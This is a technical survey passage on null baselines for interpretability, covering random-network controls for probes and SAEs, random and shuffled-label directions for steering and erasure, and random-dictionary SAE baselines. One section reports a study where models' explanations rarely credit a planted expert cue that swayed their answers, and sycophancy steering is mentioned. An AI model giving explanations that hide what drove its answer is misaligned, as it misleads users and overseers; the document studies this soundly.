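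The test takes little compute for probes, because random networks need no training and researchers can reuse the saved activations. It takes much more for SAEs. Heap and colleagues trained each of their main SAEs on 100 million tokens, and doing this 99 times for every layer of a large model would be impractical for many groups. Twenty null networks are enough to reach p < 0.05, but only if the real network outperforms all of them. If even one null does as well, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

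The p-value depends on how many randomly initialised networks score below the trained one, not on the size of the gap. Suppose a probe scores 82% on a trained network and between 79% and 81% on 99 randomly initialised ones, and guessing would score 50%. The p-value is 0.01, and it would still be 0.01 if the probe scored 95% on the trained network. But at 82%, training accounts for only about 2 of the 32 points above chance, because the probe already gets about 30 of them on a randomly initialised network.

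The experiment on places shows a similar pattern. The probe's R² (the share of the variation in coordinates that it explains) was about 0.45 on Pythia's embeddings and about 0.38 after the embeddings had passed through random layers. According to the paper, the trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. Yet by the end of the network the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the null scores, so those scores must have varied very little. A reader needs the trained network's score and the average and spread of the null scores to see that the effect is reliable but modest.

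### What each kind of null network rules out

Each kind of null keeps different parts of the real case, so beating it rules out a different explanation.

| Null | What stays the same | What the finding can't be due to if the trained network beats the null |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | The architecture and text alone |
| All weights random except the embeddings | The learned embeddings as well | Information already in the embeddings |
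| One block of layers random | All the other learned weights | The rest of the network without that block's learned weights |
| Activations randomly rotated | All distances and angles between activations | A property that any set of axes would have |
| Labels shuffled | The network and its activations | The method's ability to fit arbitrary labels |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network learned early on | Early learning alone |

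"Random weights" can mean several things, including the network's weights at step 0, before training, and random weights matched in scale to the learned ones. Heap and colleagues found that the scale-matched networks resembled the trained network more than the step 0 networks did, especially in the size of the SAE's activations in larger models. A trained network could therefore score better than its step 0 version partly because its weights had grown. Comparing it with a scale-matched network removes that explanation.

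Randomising one block is a more specific test, but it can also disrupt the later blocks, which were trained to use that block's normal output. If a circuit in block 9 disappears after researchers randomise block 5, block 5 is not necessarily part of the mechanism.

Randomly rotating the activations is useful for testing claims about single neurons, because it replaces each neuron's value with a mixture of all the neurons' values. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, random directions produced readable patterns as often as neurons did, so the neurons would have failed this test. The test is useless for linear probes, because rotation doesn't change the accuracy they can reach. A probe with weights w outputs w·x on activations x. After a rotation R, a probe with weights Rw gives the same output, since (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x.

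A partly trained checkpoint is a useful comparison if researchers know when in training a behaviour appeared. If the network can't yet do the Mary and John task but the analysis already returns the proposed circuit, the circuit can't be the whole explanation of the behaviour.

A control with shuffled labels is easy to beat, since even the probe on a random BERT would do better than one trained on shuffled sentiment labels. Shuffling within groups makes the test harder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning leads to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, which keeps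 the success rate at each position unchanged. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

### Networks that solve physics equations

Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, ran into the same problem with shuffling in physics-informed neural networks. Such a network takes a position x and a time t and outputs the value u of a differential equation's solution, such as the temperature of a rod. Its training penalises any output that violates the equation. Patil and colleagues trained SAEs on these networks and looked for features that follow physical quantities, such as how steep the solution is at each point.

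Comparing a quantity with a version whose values are shuffled across the grid points doesn't distinguish learned structure from ordinary smoothness. Physical quantities usually vary smoothly, as do the activations of almost any network that takes x and t as input, and shuffling removes that smoothness. All of the quantities beat their shuffled versions by more than five standard deviations.

They replaced it with 20 null networks for each of the six equations used to develop the method. Five were untrained, and 15 were trained on the other five equations. Each null network had its own SAE and probes. Training had failed on two of the six equations, but most of the networks trained on other equations had learned to produce realistic solutions to those equations, so they should be a more demanding comparison than the untrained ones.

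The best SAE feature beat the 95th percentile of the nulls for 13 of 25 quantities, and a probe on the full layer did so for 16. Chance would produce one or two. The clearest case was Burgers' equation, whose solution develops a shock (a very steep front). A probe recovered the steepness with an R² of 0.850, compared with 0.425 for the 95th percentile of the nulls. For the heat equation, no SAE feature beat the nulls, although the network's solution was accurate to 0.1%. The equation's solution is so smooth that probes reached an R² near 1 on every network, so the comparison could not show an effect of training.

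The 95th percentile is a slightly looser standard than it seems, because with 20 nulls a trained network can exceed it while one null still scores higher, which gives p = 0.095 by the formula above. The 15 trained nulls also aren't independent draws, because they come from only five equations.

To guard against having tuned the analysis to their results, Patil and colleagues fixed five predictions and the scoring rules before training networks on three new equations. They predicted, for instance, that probes would recover the separate terms of each equation better than in the nulls, by a margin of at least 0.05. All five predictions held, with 23 of 24 individual checks passing. Afterwards they tried a simpler explanation, which was that the hidden layer only repeats the network's output and the probe calculates the terms from that. They predicted each term from a cubic polynomial in x, t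 and the output:

| Term in the three new equations | R² from the hidden layer | 95th percentile of the nulls | R² from the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advection (how the flow carries u along) | 0.993 to 0.999 | 0.558 to 0.819 | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Diffusion (how u spreads out) | 0.988 to 0.998 | 0.149 to 0.616 | 0.36 to 0.70 |

The probe recovers both kinds of term much better from the trained network than from the null networks. But the polynomial recovers most of the advection terms without using anything inside the network, so only the diffusion terms give good evidence that the hidden layer contains information beyond what is in the output. Comparing with the null networks couldn't show this, because their outputs solve different equations or none. The comparison between the polynomial and the probe is rough, since the polynomial had 20 inputs and the probe had 128.

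Five of the 13 successful SAE results came from the two equations that the networks had failed to solve. One of these equations described a wave moving at speed 30, and the network's error on it was almost as large as the solution itself. The results for all four of its quantities still exceeded those from the null networks. The best SAE feature had an average correlation of 0.94 with x − 30t, a coordinate that moves with the wave. But x ran only from −1 to 1 while 30t ran from 0 to 30, so this coordinate depends almost entirely on time. After the researchers removed the effect of time, the correlation was −0.04. The feature had outperformed the null networks by tracking time, so the label "moving coordinate" was wrong.

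### Random networks that compute something useful

Some researchers object that random networks do compute useful functions, so a positive result on one need not be an error. Heap and colleagues give a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose that the activations are x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of features, most of them near zero, and the matrix D squeezes them into fewer dimensions. A layer with random weights W turns this into:

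Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

After the random layer, the same sparse features z remain, with WD in place of D, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Text has sparse features of this kind because each position holds only one token from a large vocabulary. In further experiments, small random networks produced outputs that looked sparse even when the inputs were unstructured noise. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve structure or add it.

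The objection is right that the "Stark" feature is a real feature of the random network's activations. It would be accurate to report that this direction is active on the token "Stark", but claiming that training produced the feature requires a comparison with random networks, which this feature would fail. The same applies to sentiment, which a probe can read from a random BERT even though that network has never learned that "awful" is negative.

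The embeddings complicate the second kind of claim. In the experiment on places, the null networks kept Pythia's learned embeddings, which contained a good deal of geographic information. If a later layer had done no better than those null networks, Pythia would still have learned where places are, but there would be no evidence that the layer had added anything.

A failure to beat random networks also doesn't show that the trained network doesn't use the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech, since the layers that didn't beat the null still carried the information, much of it from the embeddings. GPT-2 small has to track which names are in the sentence to choose "Mary", but a random network's activations would probably reveal the names too. Activation patching can test whether the trained network uses that information. A random network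 has no correct answers to disrupt, so the null for patching has to be another change to the same trained network.

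## Steering and probing directions: effects per prompt and matched control directions

Researchers also add or erase a direction in a trained network's activations. As the null comparison, they do the same with another direction in the same network.

### How researchers find and test a direction

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a standard method, contrastive activation addition (CAA). They took questions with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows a behaviour such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. They ran the model on each question with each answer filled in and recorded the residual stream at the answer's letter. The steering vector v is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour minus the activation for the other answer, averaged over all the questions.

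Researchers can steer a model by adding λv to the activations at the last token of a new question, where v is the direction and λ sets the strength. They can also erase the direction by removing the part of the activation h that lies along it, which leaves h − (h·v)v if v has length 1. A probe's weights also define a direction, so researchers can test it in the same ways.

For each item, Tan and colleagues measured the logit difference between the two answers at seven strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. If the difference rises by 3 as λ goes from −1 to 1, the slope is 1.5. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

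### How steering effects vary between prompts

Tan and colleagues tested 40 data sets on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Slopes varied widely within every behaviour, and every behaviour had some items with negative slopes. On several data sets, almost half of the items moved in the wrong direction. Some data sets had two separate clusters of items, one with negative slopes, much like the split ten-item set in the introduction. Earlier papers reported averages, which hid this variation.

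Whether the intended answer was labelled A or B explained part of the spread in steering effects. Tan and colleagues had used the two letters equally often for the intended answer, but the models were still easier to steer towards one of them, and the easier letter differed between data sets. The letter accounted for much of the variance on some data sets but left most of it unexplained on others.

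*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports a more extreme effect of the answer format. The researchers compared steering vectors with five random directions of the same length. On their standardised scale, the average effect was 4.94 with the original answer letters, about 0 with the letters swapped, and 5.49 and 4.71 with two other answer formats. The vectors therefore probably carried information about both the behaviour and the letter, and the two effects cancelled out after the swap.

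In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why some behaviours are harder to steer, using 36 data sets and the same Llama 2 model. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average describes few of them well. Authors can check how similar the directions are before steering the model.

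Newer models still show reversed effects, but not for every behaviour. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, report the mean effect together with the effect near the bottom 5% of items:

| Model | Behaviour | Items | Mean effect | Effect near the bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Less sycophancy | 128 | 4.23 | −1.50 |
| Qwen3-14B | Continuing in French | 512 | 12.5 | 7.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | Less toxic text | 512 | 1.12 | −0.29 |
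| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Continuing in French | 512 | 1.23 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Less toxic text | 512 | 2.65 | 0.61 |

The sycophancy figure is the seventh-smallest of 128 effects, so at least 7 items moved by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction, despite the large mean. In both models, the 26th-smallest of the 512 French effects was positive, so fewer than 5% of items moved in the wrong direction. These figures come from one steering strength, whereas Tan and colleagues fitted a slope over seven strengths, so the comparison with their "almost half" is rough.

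*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts barely responded to steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but it often made the text incoherent or off topic. The paper calls the prompts that barely responded "anti-steerable". Tan and colleagues use that term for items that move in the wrong direction, so the shares of anti-steerable items in the two papers measure different things.

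The best evidence for steering measures average effects. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose a layer and a strength for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tested those choices unchanged on new items. Over 109 settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the items used to make the choices and 0.124 on the new ones, so the average effects were not a product of tuning. Raj doesn't report how many items moved the wrong way, and a mean gain of 0.124 is compatible with the intended answer becoming less likely on many of them.

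### Random directions as a null

The simplest null is a random direction of the same length. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so with thousands of dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to the real one. Luo and colleagues measured this standard deviation as 0.014 over 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B. Beating such a null shows only that the real direction has more effect than directions almost perpendicular to it.

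Random directions can change the output too. Those 320 random directions averaged 26.5% of the real direction's effect on sycophancy. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. At the lower strength, steering towards the outcome raised it by 23.7 points compared with the random direction, but by only about 17 compared with no steering. Steering away from the outcome lowered it by 17.8 points compared with the random direction and about 24 compared with no steering. The researchers used only one random direction, and another could have shifted the comparison the other way.

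Subtracting the steering vector is a further check that takes little extra work. If adding and subtracting it move the output in the same direction, general disruption is a likely cause. Adding Luo and colleagues' sycophancy vector had an effect of +4.23, and subtracting it had an effect of similar size in the opposite direction, −3.90. Raj found that steering in either direction raised the hallucination score when models wrote free text, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, although the same vectors had worked on multiple-choice questions.

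### Directions built from shuffled labels

For a stricter null, researchers reuse the original examples but swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs, which flips the sign of those pairs' differences, and then average all the differences as before. The swaps break the consistent link with the behaviour without changing the prompts or the procedure.

Luo and colleagues compared three kinds of null directions for the sycophancy vector, with 320 of each. They adjusted the strength of every direction, including the sycophancy vector, so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount, measured by KL divergence.

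| Null | 95th percentile of effects | Draws that beat the real effect (4.23) | SD of cosine with the real direction | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The real direction clearly beat both kinds of random direction, but its p-value against the shuffled directions was 0.016, above the preset threshold of 0.01. The four shuffled directions that beat it had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were nearly the same direction.

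Shuffling leaves these near copies because it doesn't remove what the differences have in common. Suppose that each difference has length 1 and consists of a shared part of length 0.6 and an individual part of length 0.8, which is perpendicular to the shared part and to the other individual parts. Averaging n differences with random signs shrinks both parts by a factor of about √n, so the average's cosine with the shared direction is typically about 0.6 or −0.6, whatever n is. The corresponding figure for Luo and colleagues' data was 0.606, close to the SD of 0.577 that they measured.

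A real direction that does no better than this null may therefore have been compared with weaker versions of itself. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines, which requires no further runs of the model. Comparing a real direction with the mean effect of shuffled directions can lead to the opposite mistake. Shuffled directions are as likely to point against the real one as with it, so their effects can average to zero even when individual draws have large effects. Raj reports a mean effect near zero for shuffled directions, but also compares each real effect with the upper end of 20 shuffled draws, which is more informative.

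### Whether explanations use what caused the answer

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used both random and shuffled nulls to test the claim that when a language model explains an answer it has already given, the computation behind the explanation uses whatever caused the answer.

To know what caused a model's answer, Eftekharizadeh added the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions, where X was always a wrong option. This cue raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models' explanations attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

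Eftekharizadeh then ran each question with the expert naming a different wrong option, X′, and recorded how the activations changed. From these changes, Eftekharizadeh estimated a contribution for each of up to seven option letters. The direction for a new item is the contribution of X′ minus that of X, scaled to length 1. The estimates explained 94% to 97% of the variation in the changes on unseen items, so the activations contained the cue.

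The necessity test erases this direction at the end of the question and measures the change in the probabilities for the explanation's first token. The interchange test replaces the part of the activation along the direction with the value it takes when the expert names X′. An effect of 1 means the edit shifts the probabilities as far towards X′ as changing the expert's choice does.

Before looking at the test items, Eftekharizadeh fixed a criterion that each comparison with a null had to meet in full:

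- The 95% confidence interval for the real direction's effect excludes zero.
- The size of the null's effect divided by the size of the real effect has an upper 95% confidence bound below 0.50.
- The confidence interval for the null's effect lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

The last condition excluded nothing in practice, because the largest real effect in the study was 0.0028 and even a null with 30 times that effect could have passed.

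| Model | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0000 | −0.0002 | No clear effect |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.00001 | 0.0001 | Tiny effect of replacing, criterion not met |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0028 | 0.0000 | Clear effect of erasing, mostly matched by shuffled labels |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | −0.0006 | 0.0005 | Criterion met for replacing |

### Why a random direction would have missed the problem

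For Llama-3.2-3B, the random null direction was drawn to match the pattern of variation in the activations at that layer. Erasing it had effects of −0.0010, −0.0003 and −0.0007 over three draws. The real direction's effect was higher by 0.0032 to 0.0038, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for each draw. With only this control, a paper could have reported that the explanation used the cue.

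Erasing a direction built from shuffled option labels had effects of 0.0018, 0.0022 and 0.0017, or 61% to 76% of the real direction's effect. The criterion required an upper confidence bound below 50%, but the highest observed bound was 100%. The random direction had the right general geometry, but Eftekharizadeh hadn't built it from the differences between cued prompts, so comparing against it couldn't show how much of the effect comes from erasing any direction made from those differences.

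The problem goes undetected with the random control only under the usual test of whether the real effect is larger than the control's. Under Eftekharizadeh's 50% rule, the real direction also failed against the random null in two of the three draws, because the rule uses the size of the null's effect regardless of sign and takes the upper bound.

The shuffled result is harder to interpret. The option letters explain about 95% of the variation in the differences used to build the shuffled direction, so almost any combination of those differences will probably contain a good deal of information about the cue, even if it isn't about the right pair of letters. Eftekharizadeh nevertheless describes the direction as carrying no information about which option the cue named. Erasing v also has the same effect as erasing −v, so any overlap with the real direction matters, whether the cosine between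 the two is positive or negative. Eftekharizadeh doesn't report the cosines, which would show how large the overlap was.

The result is good evidence that most of the effect isn't specific to the pair X and X′, but weaker evidence that the cue had no influence, especially since the real effect was reliably larger than the shuffled one in two of three draws. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that this test did not establish the claim, because the explanation could use the cue in a way that none of the tests examined.

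### Matching the size of the edit

Two directions of the same length can produce edits of very different sizes. If an activation is (6, 2), erasing the direction (1, 0) removes 6, while erasing (0, 1) removes 2. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured how much each intervention changed the activations. The table gives the typical edit size for each null divided by the edit size for the real direction.

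| Model and test | Shuffled labels | Random | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, erasing | 0.83–1.04 | about 1.9 | Little for shuffled labels; random effect exaggerated |
| Qwen3-8B, erasing | 1.5–1.7 | 3.3–3.5 | Nulls look too strong |
| Llama-3.2-1B, replacing | 0.36–0.39 | 0.08–0.09 | Nulls look too weak |

A null with a larger edit than the real direction can match its effect through size alone, so a real mechanism may fail the comparison. This makes Qwen3-8B's failure on the necessity test hard to interpret. The shuffled comparison for Llama-3.2-3B doesn't have this problem, so it is the most informative comparison in the study. The random null for that model had an edit nearly twice as large as the real one and moved the output the wrong way, so its extra size probably increased the real direction's advantage.

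When a null's edit is smaller than the real one, the real direction looks more special than it should. Llama-3.2-1B met the criterion on all six interchange comparisons, and the shuffled nulls produced 16% to 23% of the real effect. But the nulls' edits were also little more than a third the size of the real edit. If effects grew in proportion to the edit, equal edits would raise those figures to roughly 40% to 65%, and the model might no longer meet the criterion. Eftekharizadeh reports both the result and the difference in edit size, and doesn't rescale the effects.

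Equal-sized edits aren't always the fairest comparison. The interchange test changes the activation along the chosen direction by the difference between its values for the two cues. That difference will be larger along a direction that carries the cue, so part of the imbalance in edit size comes from the property being tested. An equally large edit along a null direction would set the activation to a value that the model never produces with either cue. Reporting results with and without equal-sized edits would show how much they depend on this choice.

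Controls are easier to match when researchers add a vector, because the vector's length is the size of the edit. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) accepted a control vector only if its length exactly equalled the real vector's at 16-bit precision. Vectors of equal length can still disrupt a model by different amounts, so Luo and colleagues matched controls by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. Raj used both kinds of control, and the real directions outperformed each kind on average.

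### Searching many features for the best direction

A researcher who reports the best of thousands of directions must run the same search on the null, just as when choosing the best of 12 layers. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B 20 open-ended questions, such as what fascinates it, and 20 practical ones, such as how to make tomato soup. They sampled 100 answers to each question, then searched about 32,000 SAE features for ones more active in answers with philosophical vocabulary than in practical answers.

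To build the null distribution, they shuffled the answers between groups 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference across all features. These maxima averaged 1.43, and 95% of them lay between 0.60 and 3.34. The largest real difference was 31.55, which no shuffle reached, so p was about 0.005 by the formula in the previous section.

The feature they went on to study most closely did not have the largest difference, but its difference of 11.87 was still far above the range of the maxima. A reader can check any feature against the distribution of these maxima, because that distribution already accounts for the whole search.

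The researchers shuffled single answers in this test, but 100 answers to the same question are related, so the null distribution is probably too narrow. Shuffling whole questions would be stricter. The null distribution also represents groups that don't differ at all, whereas answers about consciousness and soup differ in many ways. Passing the test therefore shows that some feature tracks the difference between the groups, but not that the feature is about philosophy.

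Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen released all the generated text and a script that recalculates every number in the paper and stops if one doesn't match. Readers can therefore calculate the rate for each prompt, which matters for one of the main results, that suppressing three features together made the model fill some answers with invented codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount. Four of the seven were among the 12 soup recipes, two were among the 12 answers about changing a tyre, and three of the six prompts had none. The overall rate of 9.7% therefore describes few of the prompts, but the codes were still more common than with random directions on the recipes alone (4 of 12 against 2 of 400).

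By a broader measure of broken text, which includes repeating the same word many times, the random directions damaged 8.5% of answers, compared with 4.2% for the three features. The conclusion that the features do something distinctive therefore depends on which kind of damage is measured.

### A table for reporting directions

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) reports the observed score with the mean and range of 100 null draws. Two probe directions in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.601 and 0.138, and both had p = 0.010, the lowest possible value with 100 draws. Scores for random directions ranged from −0.075 to 0.075 in the first case and from −0.080 to 0.052 in the second, so readers can see that the first score is much further from its null.

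For steering or erasing, the table also needs the size of the edit and the share of items with a reversed effect. Here is such a table for erasing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-3B:

| Direction | Draws | Mean effect | Edit size (real = 1) | Items with reversed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1 | 0.0028 | 1 | not reported |
| Random | 3 | −0.0010 to −0.0003 | about 1.9 | not reported |
| Shuffled labels | 3 | 0.0017 to 0.0022 | 0.83–1.04 | not reported |

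The last column is also useful for the null directions. If a random direction moves 50% of the items the wrong way, a real direction that moves 45% of them the wrong way is hardly more consistent, however large its mean effect is.

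## Sparse autoencoders: random baselines, and the baseline that was not run

An SAE produces tens of thousands of directions, so a null model for it needs a dictionary of random directions. Heap and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on random networks. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead.

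An SAE's encoder computes which features are active in an activation and how strongly. Its decoder stores one direction for each feature and rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features. When researchers label a feature, steer with it or erase it, they assume that its direction corresponds to something the network represents. If an SAE with random directions does as well on the usual tests as one with learned directions, those tests don't support the assumption.

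### Artificial data with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial activations from features they had chosen. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them with random strengths. The most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, both matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

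Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. Much of this mismatch arises because the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well without learning the rest. Rarity doesn't explain all of it, because when every feature was equally common, two of the designs still explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 features.

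The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, and it recovered far more. On a second artificial data set with correlated features, its directions had an average best cosine of 0.64 with the true ones, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three designs. Failure on artificial data is therefore avoidable, but TopK had no similar advantage over random baselines on a real language model.

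### Freezing half of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines for real activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each baseline starts from random values, and all but one part of it then trains normally.

| Baseline | What stays random | What still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The features' directions | When each feature is active |
| Nearly frozen decoder | The directions, which must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values | When each feature is active, and the directions within that limit |
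| Frozen encoder | The patterns that activate each feature | The activation thresholds and the directions |

They compared the baselines with fully trained SAEs on four tests. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. The interpretability score is much like the one Heap and colleagues used: a language model uses each feature's description to predict which of 100 new passages activate that feature. Sparse probing predicts a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most relevant feature. Causal editing swaps feature values to change one fact without changing others, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language Parisians speak.

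The best baseline scored 0.79 on explained variance, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. The scores were 0.87 and 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. However, these figures don't all come from the same baseline. Here are the results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
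| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single random SAE did as well as the trained one on every test. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly at editing, while the nearly frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but was 0.06 behind on probing. Reporting the best baseline for each test is still a reasonable way to find out what each test can detect.

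### Whether the baselines "match" trained SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues describe the baselines as matching fully trained SAEs. They measured two SAE designs at three layers with three random seeds each, and tried two ways of drawing the random values for the fully frozen baselines. This gives 30 comparisons per test, and the table shows in how many of them the trained SAE was significantly better.

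| Test | Nearly frozen decoder | Frozen decoder or encoder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 | 30 of 30 |
| Probing | 2 of 6 | 19 of 24 | 21 of 30 |
| Editing | 0 of 6 | 20 of 24 | 20 of 30 |

If training made no difference, only one or two comparisons in 30 should reach p < 0.05. The comparisons aren't independent, because each trained SAE appears in five of them, but trained SAEs clearly tend to beat SAEs with a fully random half. Only the nearly frozen decoder can fairly be said to "match" trained SAEs, and mainly on editing.

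Even where a difference isn't significant, three seeds can't show that the scores are equal. On probing at layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.721 (standard deviation 0.026) and the frozen decoder scored 0.692 (standard deviation 0.014). The gap is 0.029, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.08, so the data are compatible with no gap or with one nearly three times as large as observed. To demonstrate a match, researchers would have to say in advance what gap is too small to matter, such as 0.02, and then show that the whole interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02. With this much variation, they would need about ten seeds even if the observed gap were zero.

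A small gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder means that the learned directions contribute something to the score, though most of it has another source, whereas no gap would mean that they contribute nothing. Guessing gives 0.5 on probing, so the trained SAE scores 0.221 above chance and the frozen decoder 0.192 above it, or 87% as much. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary explains this, because among tens of thousands of random features a few will line up with almost any concept. A reader who saw only the trained SAE's score of 0.72 might credit all of it to learned features.

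The tests are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran standard SAE benchmarks five times each on one unchanged SAE and calculated the smallest reliable difference between two single runs, which was 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for single-feature probing. By that standard, the 0.03 gap on interpretability is larger than the noise, but the 0.03 gap on probing is within it. These thresholds don't include the variation from training a new SAE, so a comparison of two training methods needs a larger gap or more seeds.

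Chanin also tested the benchmarks on artificial data with an "oracle", an SAE built with the correct features. On one benchmark, which measures how well researchers can remove a misleading association by deleting features, the oracle scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. A benchmark on which a perfect SAE can score this low is poor evidence that a trained SAE is no better than a random one. Sparse probing did better, since its single-feature scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.70 with the quality of the features it was meant to detect.

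Probing can still miss large changes in an SAE's dictionary. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. Probing scores were broadly the same for every amount of data. But for one SAE design on Gemma, the share of features that closely matched a feature in the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% with 5 million tokens of training data to 29% with 50 million.

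### How far a nearly frozen direction can turn

The nearly frozen decoder is the most successful baseline on editing and also the least random. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so training can turn it by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to a given real feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. If a direction r starts exactly at right angles to a feature f, training could turn it into 0.8r + 0.6f, which stays within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature.

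Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any decoder direction can reach a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Their calculation is for perfect alignment, so it doesn't rule out a cosine similarity of 0.6, which may be enough to edit a fact.

They also tried stricter limits. The table adds their frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, and the largest cosine a direction could reach with a feature initially at right angles to it.

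| Required cosine with the random start | Largest possible cosine with the feature | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The editing score rises from 0.56 to 0.68 when the decoder directions can turn by 18 degrees, and reaches the trained level at 37 degrees. This suggests that editing needs some learning in the decoder, but only a little. In probing, the frozen decoder scores higher than the versions with some freedom to turn.

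Korznikov and colleagues interpret the same results as "lazy training", in which an SAE scores well by making small adjustments to random directions. In one of their SAEs, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most directions had barely moved. Both interpretations imply that an SAE can score well without directions that closely match real features. But the baselines aren't fully random. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every part that isn't frozen still learns, including biases and thresholds.

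### Tasks on which random dictionaries fall behind

The first version of the paper concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". A later version criticizes evaluation methods instead and says the findings are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Results on other tasks support the later version's narrower conclusion.

One such task is to control the Mary and John circuit by changing a few features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, an SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse at this than trained SAEs. The test's target is fairly well understood, so an SAE can't pass merely by having a feature that happens to correlate with a concept.

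*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match terms between databases. Its baseline is a random dictionary with the same number of features (131,072) and about the same average number active. Its measure is mean reciprocal rank, the average of a score that is 1 when the right match is ranked first, 1/2 when it is second, and so on. On the biomedical tasks, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random dictionary, which did worse than the original activations.

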